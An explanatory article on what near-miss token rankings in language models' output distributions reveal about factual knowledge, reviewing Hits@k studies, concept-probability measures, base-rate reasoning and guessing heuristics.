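# What near-miss rankings in a model's output distribution reveal about what it knows

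## What is a near miss in a model's output, and what could "knowing" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. At each step it computes a probability for every piece of text in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. In a near miss, the model's answer is wrong, but the gold answer, the one the test counts as correct, ranks close behind it. Wrong answers are often near misses, which researchers can find by looking at the probabilities of the pieces that were not picked.

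Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State while assigning a high probability to "Olympia", the correct answer. They conclude from many such cases that language models hold a good deal of correct knowledge that their answers do not express. If they are right, some errors call for better ways to extract what a model has learned rather than more training data. But their conclusion depends on what a ranking measures and what "knowledge" means for a model, and neither is obvious.

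### From scores to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, holds about 128,000 of them. For each token the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one, which gives the output distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary, where logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times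 as probable, whatever the other logits are.

The table below shows an invented example in which a model with a five-token vocabulary is asked, "What is the capital of Washington State?" The three columns of probabilities differ only because Seattle's logit changes.

| Token | Logit | If Seattle's logit is 3.35 | If Seattle's logit is 4.0 | If Seattle's logit is 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | varies | 46% | 62% | 99.9% |
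| Olympia | 3.2 | 40% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Tacoma | 1.5 | 7% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Spokane | 1.0 | 4% | 3% | 0.01% |
| The | 0.5 | 3% | 2% | 0.01% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it answers "Seattle" in all three columns. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the middle column it gives "Olympia" in about 28 draws of 100. The temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the middle column becomes 83% Seattle and 17% Olympia, and as the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Jurafsky and Martin note that people seldom use greedy decoding in practice because it produces generic and repetitive text, but Tao and colleagues use it to keep chance out of their results.

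### Rank and probability

Olympia ranks second in every column of the table, at 40%, 28% and 0.1%. In the left column, a shift of 0.15 in one logit would make it as probable as Seattle. In the right column, Seattle is about a thousand times as probable as Olympia. Reporting only that the gold answer "ranked second" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Rank preserves information about the alternatives that a small probability hides. If we remove Seattle, Olympia has 73% of the remaining probability in each of the three columns, because the other logits are the same in all three. So even at 0.1%, Olympia can be much more likely than any other alternative to Seattle.

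Chat models tend towards the right-hand side of the table. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, computed as the exponential of the distribution's average entropy. Training a raw text predictor to be an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from 12 to as little as 1.2 at the start of an output. If two tokens share all the probability, an effective number of 1.2 leaves the runner-up with less than 5%.

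The drop is steeper further down the list. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examined the first token of answers to maths problems from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013. Across the models in the study, the ratio between those two ranks ran from about a thousand to about ten million. These tokens were openers such as "First" or "Let", so the figures may not carry over to factual answers. When forced to begin with the twentieth-ranked token, the model still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% when it began with the top-ranked one. A tiny probability for an opening word is therefore not a sign of incompetence, though it might be for the name of a capital city.

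Correct answers can also rank above every wrong one and still have low probabilities. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers supplied by the user. On lists with several correct answers, the models ranked every correct answer above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of cases. In 28% to 50% of those cases, though, at least one correct answer received less than 1/n, its share under an even split among n answers. When Munot offered the models five identical copies of one correct answer, the average gap between the most and least probable copy was 17 to 79 percentage points, which the content of the answers cannot explain.

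### Answers of several tokens

The invented table has a convenience that real questions rarely offer, since its answer is a single token. In the three English question sets that Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used, only about a tenth of the gold answers were one token long. A model builds the others step by step. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that has to name the author of *The Origin of Species* first produces "Charles" and then, with "Charles" now part of the text, "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

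P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The product of an answer's token probabilities tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.66, which ranks below a one-token answer at 0.70. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version that corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. Both rules are reasonable, but the second gives the four-token answer a score of 0.90 and ranks it first.

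A common shortcut is to rank only single tokens, usually at the first step of the answer. The first token can be informative. Sok and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Llama-3.1 8B on trivia questions peaked at the first answer token, and that this one value separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. But different answers can share a first token. Tao and colleagues count a hit when a highly ranked token shares at least three consecutive characters with the gold answer. By that rule, "Charles" is a hit when the gold answer is Charles Darwin, even though the model might have been about to write "Charles Dickens".

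This problem occurs in practice. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers in which the possible first tokens of the gold answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In roughly four-fifths of them, the model had started with one of those tokens and then continued to a different answer, as when the gold answer is Adam Smith and the output is Adam Levine. A high rank for "Adam" is therefore weak evidence about which full name the model favors.

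The first token may also not be part of an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that give the answer only later, and others that open with "A" for grammar or style rather than to choose option A.

Spelling variants cause the opposite error by making a correct answer look weaker than it is. "NYC" and "New York City" are both right, and each takes probability from the other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as their example. Yeom and colleagues show it in a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral. The openings "Saint" (0.244), "St" (0.115) and "C" (0.131) all lead to accepted names, and the correct answer has a total probability of 0.501. Greedy decoding still picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had a probability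 of 0.312.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all wordings of an answer minus the probability of the one wording on the test's list. For the cathedral, if only "Saint" counts, the loss is 0.257. The gold answer then ranks second by the probability of that one wording, but first when the probabilities of all its wordings are added together, so the near miss reflects a fault in the scoring as much as one in the model.

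### Three places to read a ranking

The output distribution is the most direct place to look, if the developer reveals it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and found that only OpenAI's GPT models still return token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude never returned them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models with public weights, anyone with the hardware can compute the full distribution.

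A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and with public weights a researcher can also convert the state at any layer into a token ranking, as though that layer were the last. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked factual answers in this way. Single-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, whereas the first token of a longer answer appeared only at layer 25 in both. The same layer can therefore rank one answer first while another has not yet reached the top, partly because the answers differ in length.

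The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and rank the answers by how often they occur. It requires only the ability to send questions, but finding rare answers takes many draws. Gekhman and colleagues used 1,000 per question. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing Without Naming* that an answer with a 10% chance on each draw is missing from 20 draws 12% of the time. An answer that never appears in 20 draws may still have a chance of up to about 14% per draw, at the usual 95% confidence level.

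### Five things "the model knows it" may mean

Saying that a model knew the capital was Olympia could mean that the network stores the fact, that the model ranks Olympia above the alternatives, that it recognises Olympia when given the name, that it produces Olympia when asked, or that it does so under any phrasing and reasons correctly from the answer. A near miss is much more informative about some of these claims than about others.

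A near miss counts directly against knowledge if knowing means producing the correct answer. Under greedy decoding, it is a failure by definition. Under sampling, the model in the table produces Olympia in anywhere from 0.1% to 40% of attempts, and there is no agreed rate at which a model counts as producing an answer. If knowledge is instead the share of correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order, as Gekhman and colleagues propose, the model earns partial credit because it ranks Olympia above Tacoma and Spokane but below Seattle.

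Whether a model recognises an answer depends on which alternatives the test offers. Removing Seattle from the options moves Olympia from second place to first. A model can also recognise a word that it consistently fails to produce. Xia and colleagues gave models a definition and asked for the word. For the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. Their six models failed this persistently to produce 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, a set they had built to be harder. Among the failures with a clear recognition result, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

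Those ratios overstate what the models had learned, because a reader who has never seen a word can still use its definition to pick the right option. Xia and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose the substitute in 28% to 41% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose the correct word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the substitute, so inference from the definition explains some of the recognition but probably not all of it.

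People usually cite near misses as evidence that a model has stored a fact, but this evidence is indirect. A model that had learned only that Olympia is a well-known city in Washington would also rank it highly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test storage differently, by checking whether a model can complete the fact when it sees the passage that originally led up to it. They say a model "knows" a fact only if it gets the fact right across phrasings and in both directions, from band to venue and from venue to band. By that standard, a near miss on one question is a single observation that counts against the model knowing the fact.

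A still stricter view of knowledge requires a belief to fit with the rest of what the model accepts, and even a top-ranked answer can fail this test. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. These answers contradict each other, so on this view the model does not know that platypuses are mammals.

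That strict view is one of five philosophical definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues translate into terms a researcher could test. Four of the five require belief, defined as high confidence in a statement relative to its alternatives. By that standard, the model in the right-hand column of the table believes that the capital is Seattle, and the one on the left, at 46% against 40%, hardly believes anything, so neither knows that it is Olympia. The fifth definition treats knowledge as basic and requires only that the fact be in the model's "knowledge bank". This is the closest of the five to storage, so a near miss could most easily count as evidence of knowledge under this definition. It was also the least popular in their survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 84% disagreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists.

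## Do models hold correct answers just below the one they give?

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which language models fill in the missing word of a factual sentence. One of its scores was precision-at-k, the share of sentences for which the missing word was among the model's k highest-ranked tokens.

One reason to treat such rankings as evidence of knowledge is the size of the vocabulary. If a model ranked 128,000 tokens at random, a particular one would land in the top five about once in 25,600 questions. So when "Olympia" ranks second, something the model has learned put it there, and the obvious candidate is the fact that Olympia is the capital. Independent research also suggests that models store more facts than they produce in their answers. Calderon and colleagues concluded that frontier models, the most capable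 ones, encode nearly all facts but fail to recall many of them.

Rank also helps to predict which errors a model can correct. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four small models about 2,256 facts, such as the country a person is a citizen of, and then repeated the questions as multiple choice. When shown the options, three of the models corrected 52% to 60% of their wrong answers, while the smallest corrected only 6%. Rana calls these corrected errors "near misses", a different use of the term from ours. Rana ranked each right answer only against others of its kind, such as 24 countries, so that it could not rank highly just because it was a country. When one corrected error was compared with one uncorrected error from the same model, the right answer had ranked higher in the corrected one 77% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sok and colleagues found a similar pattern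 when they supplied the first token of the gold answer. This fixed 65.5% of errors if that token had ranked second to fifth and 30.3% if it had ranked below 1,000th.

These results are good evidence that an answer's rank isn't just noise, but they don't establish that the model had stored the fact. A partial clue could have the same effect. For example, a Spanish-sounding name might raise Argentina's rank and also help a model pick Argentina from four options.

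### The Hits@k study

In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Tao and colleagues used rankings to estimate how much a model knows. They took questions from DBpedia, a database of general facts derived from Wikipedia, and from IMDB and GoodReads, which cover films and books. They grouped the entities in each dataset by popularity, with the most frequent 10% in the top group. The nine models were five of Meta's Llama models, three of Alibaba's Qwen2 models and Mistral-7B. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the "7B" in Mistral-7B means 7 billion), which are the values that training adjusts.

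The prompt asked for an answer in as few words as possible and told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know. As an example, it included a question about the capital of an invented country, with "unsure" as the answer. For each of the N questions, the researchers checked whether the gold answer matched any of the k highest-ranked tokens:

Hits@k = (number of questions with a match in the top k) / N

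For Llama-3-8B on DBpedia, the paper reports a rise from 17.2% at k = 1 to 57.9% at k = 5. At k = 100, the figure for popular entities is 90.5%. The k = 5 result is uncertain because the appendix gives 48.3% for popular entities, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for rare ones, and no average of those three can reach 57.9%. The rise from k = 1 is large with either set of figures.

Tao and colleagues argue that these hits reflect real knowledge rather than words that tend to occur together. The gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears in all their domains, and the two metrics rank the models differently, which they take as a sign that Hits@k measures a separate internal property. They also found that popularity affects Hits@k less than it affects accuracy, and conclude that models retain many facts about obscure entities but cannot express them.

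A measure that gave credit too easily would produce the same three patterns. It would exceed accuracy everywhere and order the models by something other than what they know. Some of the model rankings are hard to explain as differences in knowledge. At k = 100, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% on popular GoodReads entities, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored 44.2%. Qwen2-1.5B scored 75.3% on popular DBpedia entities, although it answered only 1.2% of those questions correctly.

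The effect of popularity is the most informative of the three patterns. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on DBpedia.

| Measure | Popular | Middle | Rare | Relative fall, popular to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 48% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 24% |
| Hits@10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% | 19% |
| Hits@50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% | 8% |
| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 4% |

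Accuracy nearly halves between popular and rare entities, as expected if the training data contained less about the rare ones, but Hits@100 barely changes. This is partly because a score near 100% has little room to vary, but the gap also appears on IMDB, where scores are lower. Accuracy there fell from 20.7% to 2.2%, while Hits@100 fell only from 69.7% to 53.5%. Either the model learned obscure facts almost as well as famous ones, or many of the hits at k = 100 don't depend on the model having learned the fact.

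### What counts as a hit

The three-character matching rule makes the second explanation more likely. For "Olympia", it accepts "Oly", but also "champion", "symptom" and "Ethiopia". For "Washington", it would accept a token such as "being", because both contain "ing".

A large k gives the model many chances to match by accident. If each token had a 2% chance of an accidental match, independently of the others, at least one of five tokens would match in 10% of questions, and at least one of 100 would match in 87%. The 2% is made up, and real tokens are not independent, but a rate that is negligible for one token can account for most of the score at k = 100. This problem affects the results at k = 5 much less.

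Neither the study's main text nor its appendices include a control for chance, such as scoring each ranking against the gold answer to a different question. The rate of accidental matches is therefore unknown, and so is how much of the 90.5% reflects knowledge of the facts.

Overcounting seems to occur even at k = 1. Tao and colleagues describe the 17.2% as Llama-3-8B's standard accuracy, but they also report that its complete answers were correct for 9.8% of popular entities and a smaller share of the others. The figures probably differ because a first token can match the gold answer even when the full answer is wrong.

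### Blocking "unsure"

Tao and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on matching fragments. When a model answered "unsure", they skipped every token in its ranking that began with "uns", was empty, had fewer than three characters or was a common function word. They added the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue from there. An attempt now counted as a success only if the model produced the right answer.

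This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on popular DBpedia entities from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama-3-70B had the largest gain in the study, from 11.2% to 23.0%, so the option to say "unsure" had displaced about as many correct answers as the model originally gave. Most other gains were smaller, such as Mistral-7B's increase from 16.5% to 16.7%.

The filter is the paper's best evidence that some correct answers rank just below the model's output, but it also suggests that there are far fewer of them than Hits@k implies. More than half of Llama-3-8B's replies on DBpedia were uninformative ("unsure", repetition or nothing at all). A gain of 3.8 percentage points means that fewer than one in thirteen of those replies became correct. The filter tries only one token per question, so it may miss answers that the model could give with a better prompt, but some of the correct answers it finds may be lucky guesses.

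The experiment also changes what a high rank means in this study. If a prompt offers "unsure" as an option and the model answers with it, the second-ranked token is often just the start of the answer the model would otherwise have given. When the model instead answers "Seattle" and "Olympia" ranks second, it has ranked a wrong capital above the right one. Some of the rise between k = 1 and k = 5 must come from the wording of the prompt.

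### Probability on the correct concept

Yeom and colleagues avoid several of these problems by measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer under all its accepted names. They call the set of wordings for one answer a concept. They start from the names listed in the dataset, typically 5 to 20 per question, and write each in six ways, varying the capital letters and the space in front. They then take the first token of every version and remove duplicates, which usually leaves 12 to 20 tokens. The probability of the concept is the sum over this set S:

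P(concept) = Σ p(v | question), for every token v in S

The researchers put 3,000 trivia and search questions to each of 18 Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow instructions. The researchers call a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 when the answer began.

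Among instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest model of each family, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures. Llama's rose from 401 of 2,559 errors in the 1B model to 780 of 1,659 in the 70B model. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail on things they know.

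Most of these cases resemble the Adam Smith example, in which the answer starts correctly and goes wrong later, so they are not near misses at the first token. Some may not be errors at all, because the researchers grade answers by comparing their text with the list of accepted names. A correct answer in an unlisted wording would be marked wrong, and it would often begin with the right token. Common openings can also match many unrelated answers. The researchers left out single capital letters and line breaks for this reason, but they describe no such exclusion for "The", with which the two smallest Qwen models sometimes began.

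The remaining cases, in which the top-ranked token belonged to a wrong answer but the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2, made up 2.9% of errors in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 6.0% in the largest. In the corresponding Llama models, they made up 3.3% and 10.2%. By this stricter count, near misses become more common with scale but account for at most about a tenth of errors.

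In these near misses, the model also gave the correct concept less probability than it did when it answered correctly. Yeom and colleagues compared the two groups in Qwen3.5-9B, keeping only cases in which the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2. Their appendix reports that this probability averaged about 0.26 in the near misses and 0.79 in the correct answers, although they describe it as the same in both groups. The near misses therefore look more like partial knowledge, or an informed guess, than like a fact the model knew securely but failed to produce.

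The splitting of probability between spellings also explains few of the near misses in large models. The researchers added up the probabilities of each candidate's spellings among the 50 highest-ranked tokens and chose the candidate with the highest total. This fixed 5.7% of the near misses in Llama's 70B base model and 6.7% in Qwen's 72B base model, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in the instruction-tuned versions. Saint Basil's Cathedral, where adding up the spellings reverses the result, is an unusual case for models of that size.

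Instruction tuning makes commitment failures more common only at some thresholds. The table gives the share of errors that are commitment failures in the two largest pairs of models.

| Minimum probability on the correct concept | Qwen2.5-72B, base | Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, base | Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 44.3% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
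| 0.2 | 41.8% | 40.7% | 39.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.3 | 34.4% | 38.1% | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.4 | 27.4% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 37.4% |

Instruction-tuned models give the correct concept a high probability more often than base models do, while base models more often give it a modest one. Instruction tuning also raises the probability of the wrong answers that win. In the stricter near misses, the probability of the winning wrong token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in instruction-tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models. Commitment failures make up only 0.4% to 2% of errors in three of the smaller Qwen base models, but this is weak evidence about their knowledge, because these models usually began with blank lines and the first token was not yet part of an answer.

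The probability on a concept is better evidence than a token's rank because probabilities must sum to 1. Every ranking has 100 tokens in its top 100, however little the model knows, but at most five answers that share no first tokens can have a probability of 0.2 each, and there may be none when the model doesn't know the answer. Adding up the probabilities of a concept's accepted names also accounts for spelling variants, and it counts only tokens that begin one of those names, so a three-letter fragment from the middle doesn't qualify. The size of the probability is also informative. In Qwen3.5-9B, 75% of answers were wrong when the correct concept had a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 31% when it had at least 0.8.

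Even so, the measure covers only the first token, and a probability of 0.2 is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer when there are few plausible answers. A model that had narrowed a question down to four countries and was guessing among them would give each about 0.25.

### Errors made with high confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers that models give with near certainty. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with a length-corrected probability of at least 0.95. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct answer's token ranked first in about 4% of cases and below 50th in more than 35%. The researchers conclude that confident errors "do not stem from near-miss confusion".

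This is compatible with Yeom and colleagues' findings because the two groups selected different errors. If a wrong answer of up to four tokens has a length-corrected probability of 0.95, its first token must have a probability of at least 0.81. That leaves less than 0.2 for all other first tokens combined, so a confident error of that length cannot be a near miss by the stricter count. Confident errors also made up only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' errors.

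The conflict with Tao and colleagues is sharper. In up to 65% of the confident errors, the gold token was in the top 50, and Hits@50 would count each of those as a fact the model has retained. Huang and colleagues take the same rankings as a sign that the correct answer has been pushed far down the vocabulary. We can't tell from the ranks alone which reading is right, because a token ranked 40th behind an answer with 95% of the probability may be there for many reasons other than the model having learned the fact.

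## How can a correct answer rank highly without being known?

A language model that never learned the capital of Washington State can still rank "Olympia" highly, because it has learned that the question calls for a city, that some cities come up more often than others, and that some of them are in Washington. A near miss shows that the model knows the capital only if the model ranks "Olympia" higher than a guesser with this general knowledge would. The base rate is how often such a guesser would rank the correct answer that high. It can be thousands of times the rate for a random ordering of the vocabulary, which would almost never put "Olympia" in the top five.

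### What a near miss is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the base rate matters. In its odds form it reads:

P(known | near miss) / P(unknown | near miss) = [P(known) / P(unknown)] × [P(near miss | known) / P(near miss | unknown)]

The first factor on the right is the odds, before seeing the ranking, that the model knows the fact. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a near miss is if the model knows the fact than if it does not.

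Suppose a model knows 30% of the facts in a test, so the starting odds that it knows a given fact are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose also that the gold answer ranks 2nd to 5th for 20% of the facts it knows. If the gold answer also ranks there for 15% of the facts it doesn't know, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33. Seeing the gold answer in those ranks then raises the odds to 0.57, a probability of about 36% that the model knows the fact. If only 0.1% of unknown facts have the gold answer there, the likelihood ratio is 200 and the probability rises to about 99%.

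The table extends the example. Its last column gives the number of equally likely answers, n, that would produce each base rate, since the gold answer would fall in one of four given places 4/n of the time.

| Base rate for places 2 to 5 | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model knows the fact | Equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 99% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 90% | 400 |
| 5% | 4 | 63% | 80 |
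| 15% | 1.33 | 36% | 27 |
| 20% | 1 | 30% | 20 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 26% | 16 |

If guessing produces a near miss 20% of the time, a near miss carries no information about whether the model knows the fact. If guessing produces near misses more often than that, a near miss is evidence against knowledge, because known answers usually rank first and guessed answers often don't. These percentages are invented, but lists this short occur in practice. Rana ranked the right country among 24, and a random order would put it in places 2 to 5 in 17% of cases.

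### Knowing what kind of answer fits

Models are good at recognising what type of answer a question needs. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a sentence about the river Paris stands on. Models correctly ranked "Seine" first, followed by "Loire", "Danube" and "Mississippi". If a model produced the same list for Orléans, which stands on the Loire, the correct answer would rank second, a near miss that required no information about Orléans.

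Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, built a setting where the base rate is easy to calculate. For their standard experiment, they invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They drew the attributes at random, so a name gave no hint of them. They then trained a small language model on biographies that stated these facts in varied wording, and tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person.

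Their measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct value. The "no knowledge" baseline is the best average loss open to a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. It equals the entropy of the attribute values:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of people with value v. With 100 equally common degree subjects, H is ln 100, or about 4.6. A model can beat the baseline only if it has learned something about particular people.

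The model first quickly learned the overall distribution of values and reached the baseline. It then stayed near that level, with almost no correct answers, for a period that grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn which person had which attributes only after this plateau.

On the plateau, an ideal guesser gives each of the 100 subjects a probability of 1%, whoever the biography is about. If we treat each subject as one candidate, the correct one lands in the top five in 5% of cases. A random ordering of the model's 32,000 tokens would put a given token in the top five about once in 6,400 questions, so learning the type of answer multiplies the rate by 320. The top 100 would always contain the correct subject, so a model could get a perfect Hits@100 on this attribute without knowing anything about any individual, even under a stricter matching rule than the three-character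 one Tao and colleagues used. The top-five rate is lower for longer lists, at 2.5% for the 200 universities and 0.6% for the 800 cities.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people not in its training data. Once the model began to learn facts about the people it was trained on, it gave confident wrong answers about the new ones, and its loss on them was worse than the baseline. The new people's attributes were random, so the model could not rank them better than chance. A high probability can therefore come from a guess, although the model was less confident about the new people than about those it had seen.

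### Common answers

Real attributes are much less evenly spread than the invented ones. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examined 41 relations from the LAMA test, such as place of birth. On average, the most common answer to a relation was correct for 22% of its questions, and the five most common covered 48%. A fixed list of those five answers, in order of frequency, would put the gold answer in places 2 to 5 in 26% of cases without using the name of the person or thing in the question. In the worked example, a base rate that high would turn a near miss into weak evidence that the model does not know the answer.

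Cao and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, behaved somewhat like such a list. They built a second test with the same relations but made every answer equally common, so that the top five answers covered only 7.8% of questions. BERT's five most frequent answers to each relation still made up 52% of its output, compared with 58% on LAMA. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new test.

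The wording of a sentence also influenced the guesses. On questions about where people had worked, "x was born in y" gave the right answer 40% of the time, and "x used to work in y" only 11%. The birth wording happened to produce cities that were common answers in the test. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the sentence suggests a set of answers and the subject only adjusts it.

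In another experiment, they added ten solved examples to each question, which raised accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mainly improved the gold answer's rank among all words. Its rank among answers of the same type rose in 33% of questions and fell in 31%, so the examples taught BERT what type of answer to give but very little about which one was right. These results come from models that are much weaker and know far fewer facts than current ones, but the 26% would be the same for any model because it depends only on the questions.

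### Clues in the question

A question often contains hints about its answer. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT correctly identified the actor Jean Marais as a native speaker of French. But it also answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Spanish for the French-speaking actor Sylvia Lopez. These errors suggest that it guessed the correct answer from the name too. When Poerner et al. removed questions whose names gave the answer away, the smaller version of BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

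*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how well such clues can predict an answer on their own. One system in the study was a simple classifier that used only sequences of one to four letters. It was trained on about 60,000 names labelled with 99 nationalities. For names it had not seen, it ranked the right nationality first in 48.1% of cases and in the top five in 71.0%, which leaves 22.9% in places 2 to 5. A random order would put it there in 4% of cases. Favouring common nationalities would have helped little, because Inoshita had limited each one to between 500 and 800 names. In the worked example, a base rate of 22.9% would lower the probability of knowledge from 30% to 27%.

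Larger models also use these shortcuts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about people who do not exist. GPT-2 XL's top three answers for citizenship included Ukraine for "Serok Nuvrome" under six phrasings of the question, and Canada for "Balo Windhair" under five. The wording of the question apparently favors Canada. An answer can therefore rank highly under several phrasings and still be a guess.

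In the same study, Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 facts that researchers often treat as known to GPT-2 XL because it completes them correctly. They found that 510 of the answers might rest on shortcuts, including 335 that might rest on the wording of the sentence alone. About 365 of the facts concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. The groups of 510 and 365 overlap, and the study's filters show only that a shortcut was available, so the true number of guesses is uncertain. But if this many first-place answers may be guesses, there is at least as much reason to doubt an answer in second place.

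### Words that rise together

The way a model computes its scores can also lift a word that nothing in the question supports. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and every token i has a fixed list of the same length, its output vector wᵢ. The logit is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

zᵢ = h · wᵢ

The difference between two logits is therefore h · (wₐ − w_b). If two tokens have nearly the same output vector, this difference is usually small and their scores move together. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) points out that words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Evidence for "Seattle" may also raise the score of "Olympia", even if the model has never connected Olympia with the word "capital".

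Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give an example in which a jester debates whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, and GPT-2 has to predict whom he chooses. Ideally "king" and "woman" would each get a probability of 0.4. GPT-2 instead gave 0.5 to "woman", 0.2 to "queen" and 0.1 to "man", so "queen" ranked second even though no queen appears in the sentence.

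The cause is that the four output vectors roughly form a parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If the parallelogram were exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", whatever the hidden state. For the probabilities, this means:

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If "king" and "woman" each have probability 0.4, their product is 0.16, and the product for "queen" and "man" must be the same. Two probabilities whose product is 0.16 add up to at least 0.8, so the four would total at least 1.6, which is impossible. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, each can have a probability of at most 0.25, and then "queen" and "man" get 0.25 as well.

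This is a special case of the softmax bottleneck, a limit that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states in general form. The true log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each context and a column for each word. The table's linear-algebra rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If the hidden state has fewer entries than that rank minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) repeats the result for current language models.

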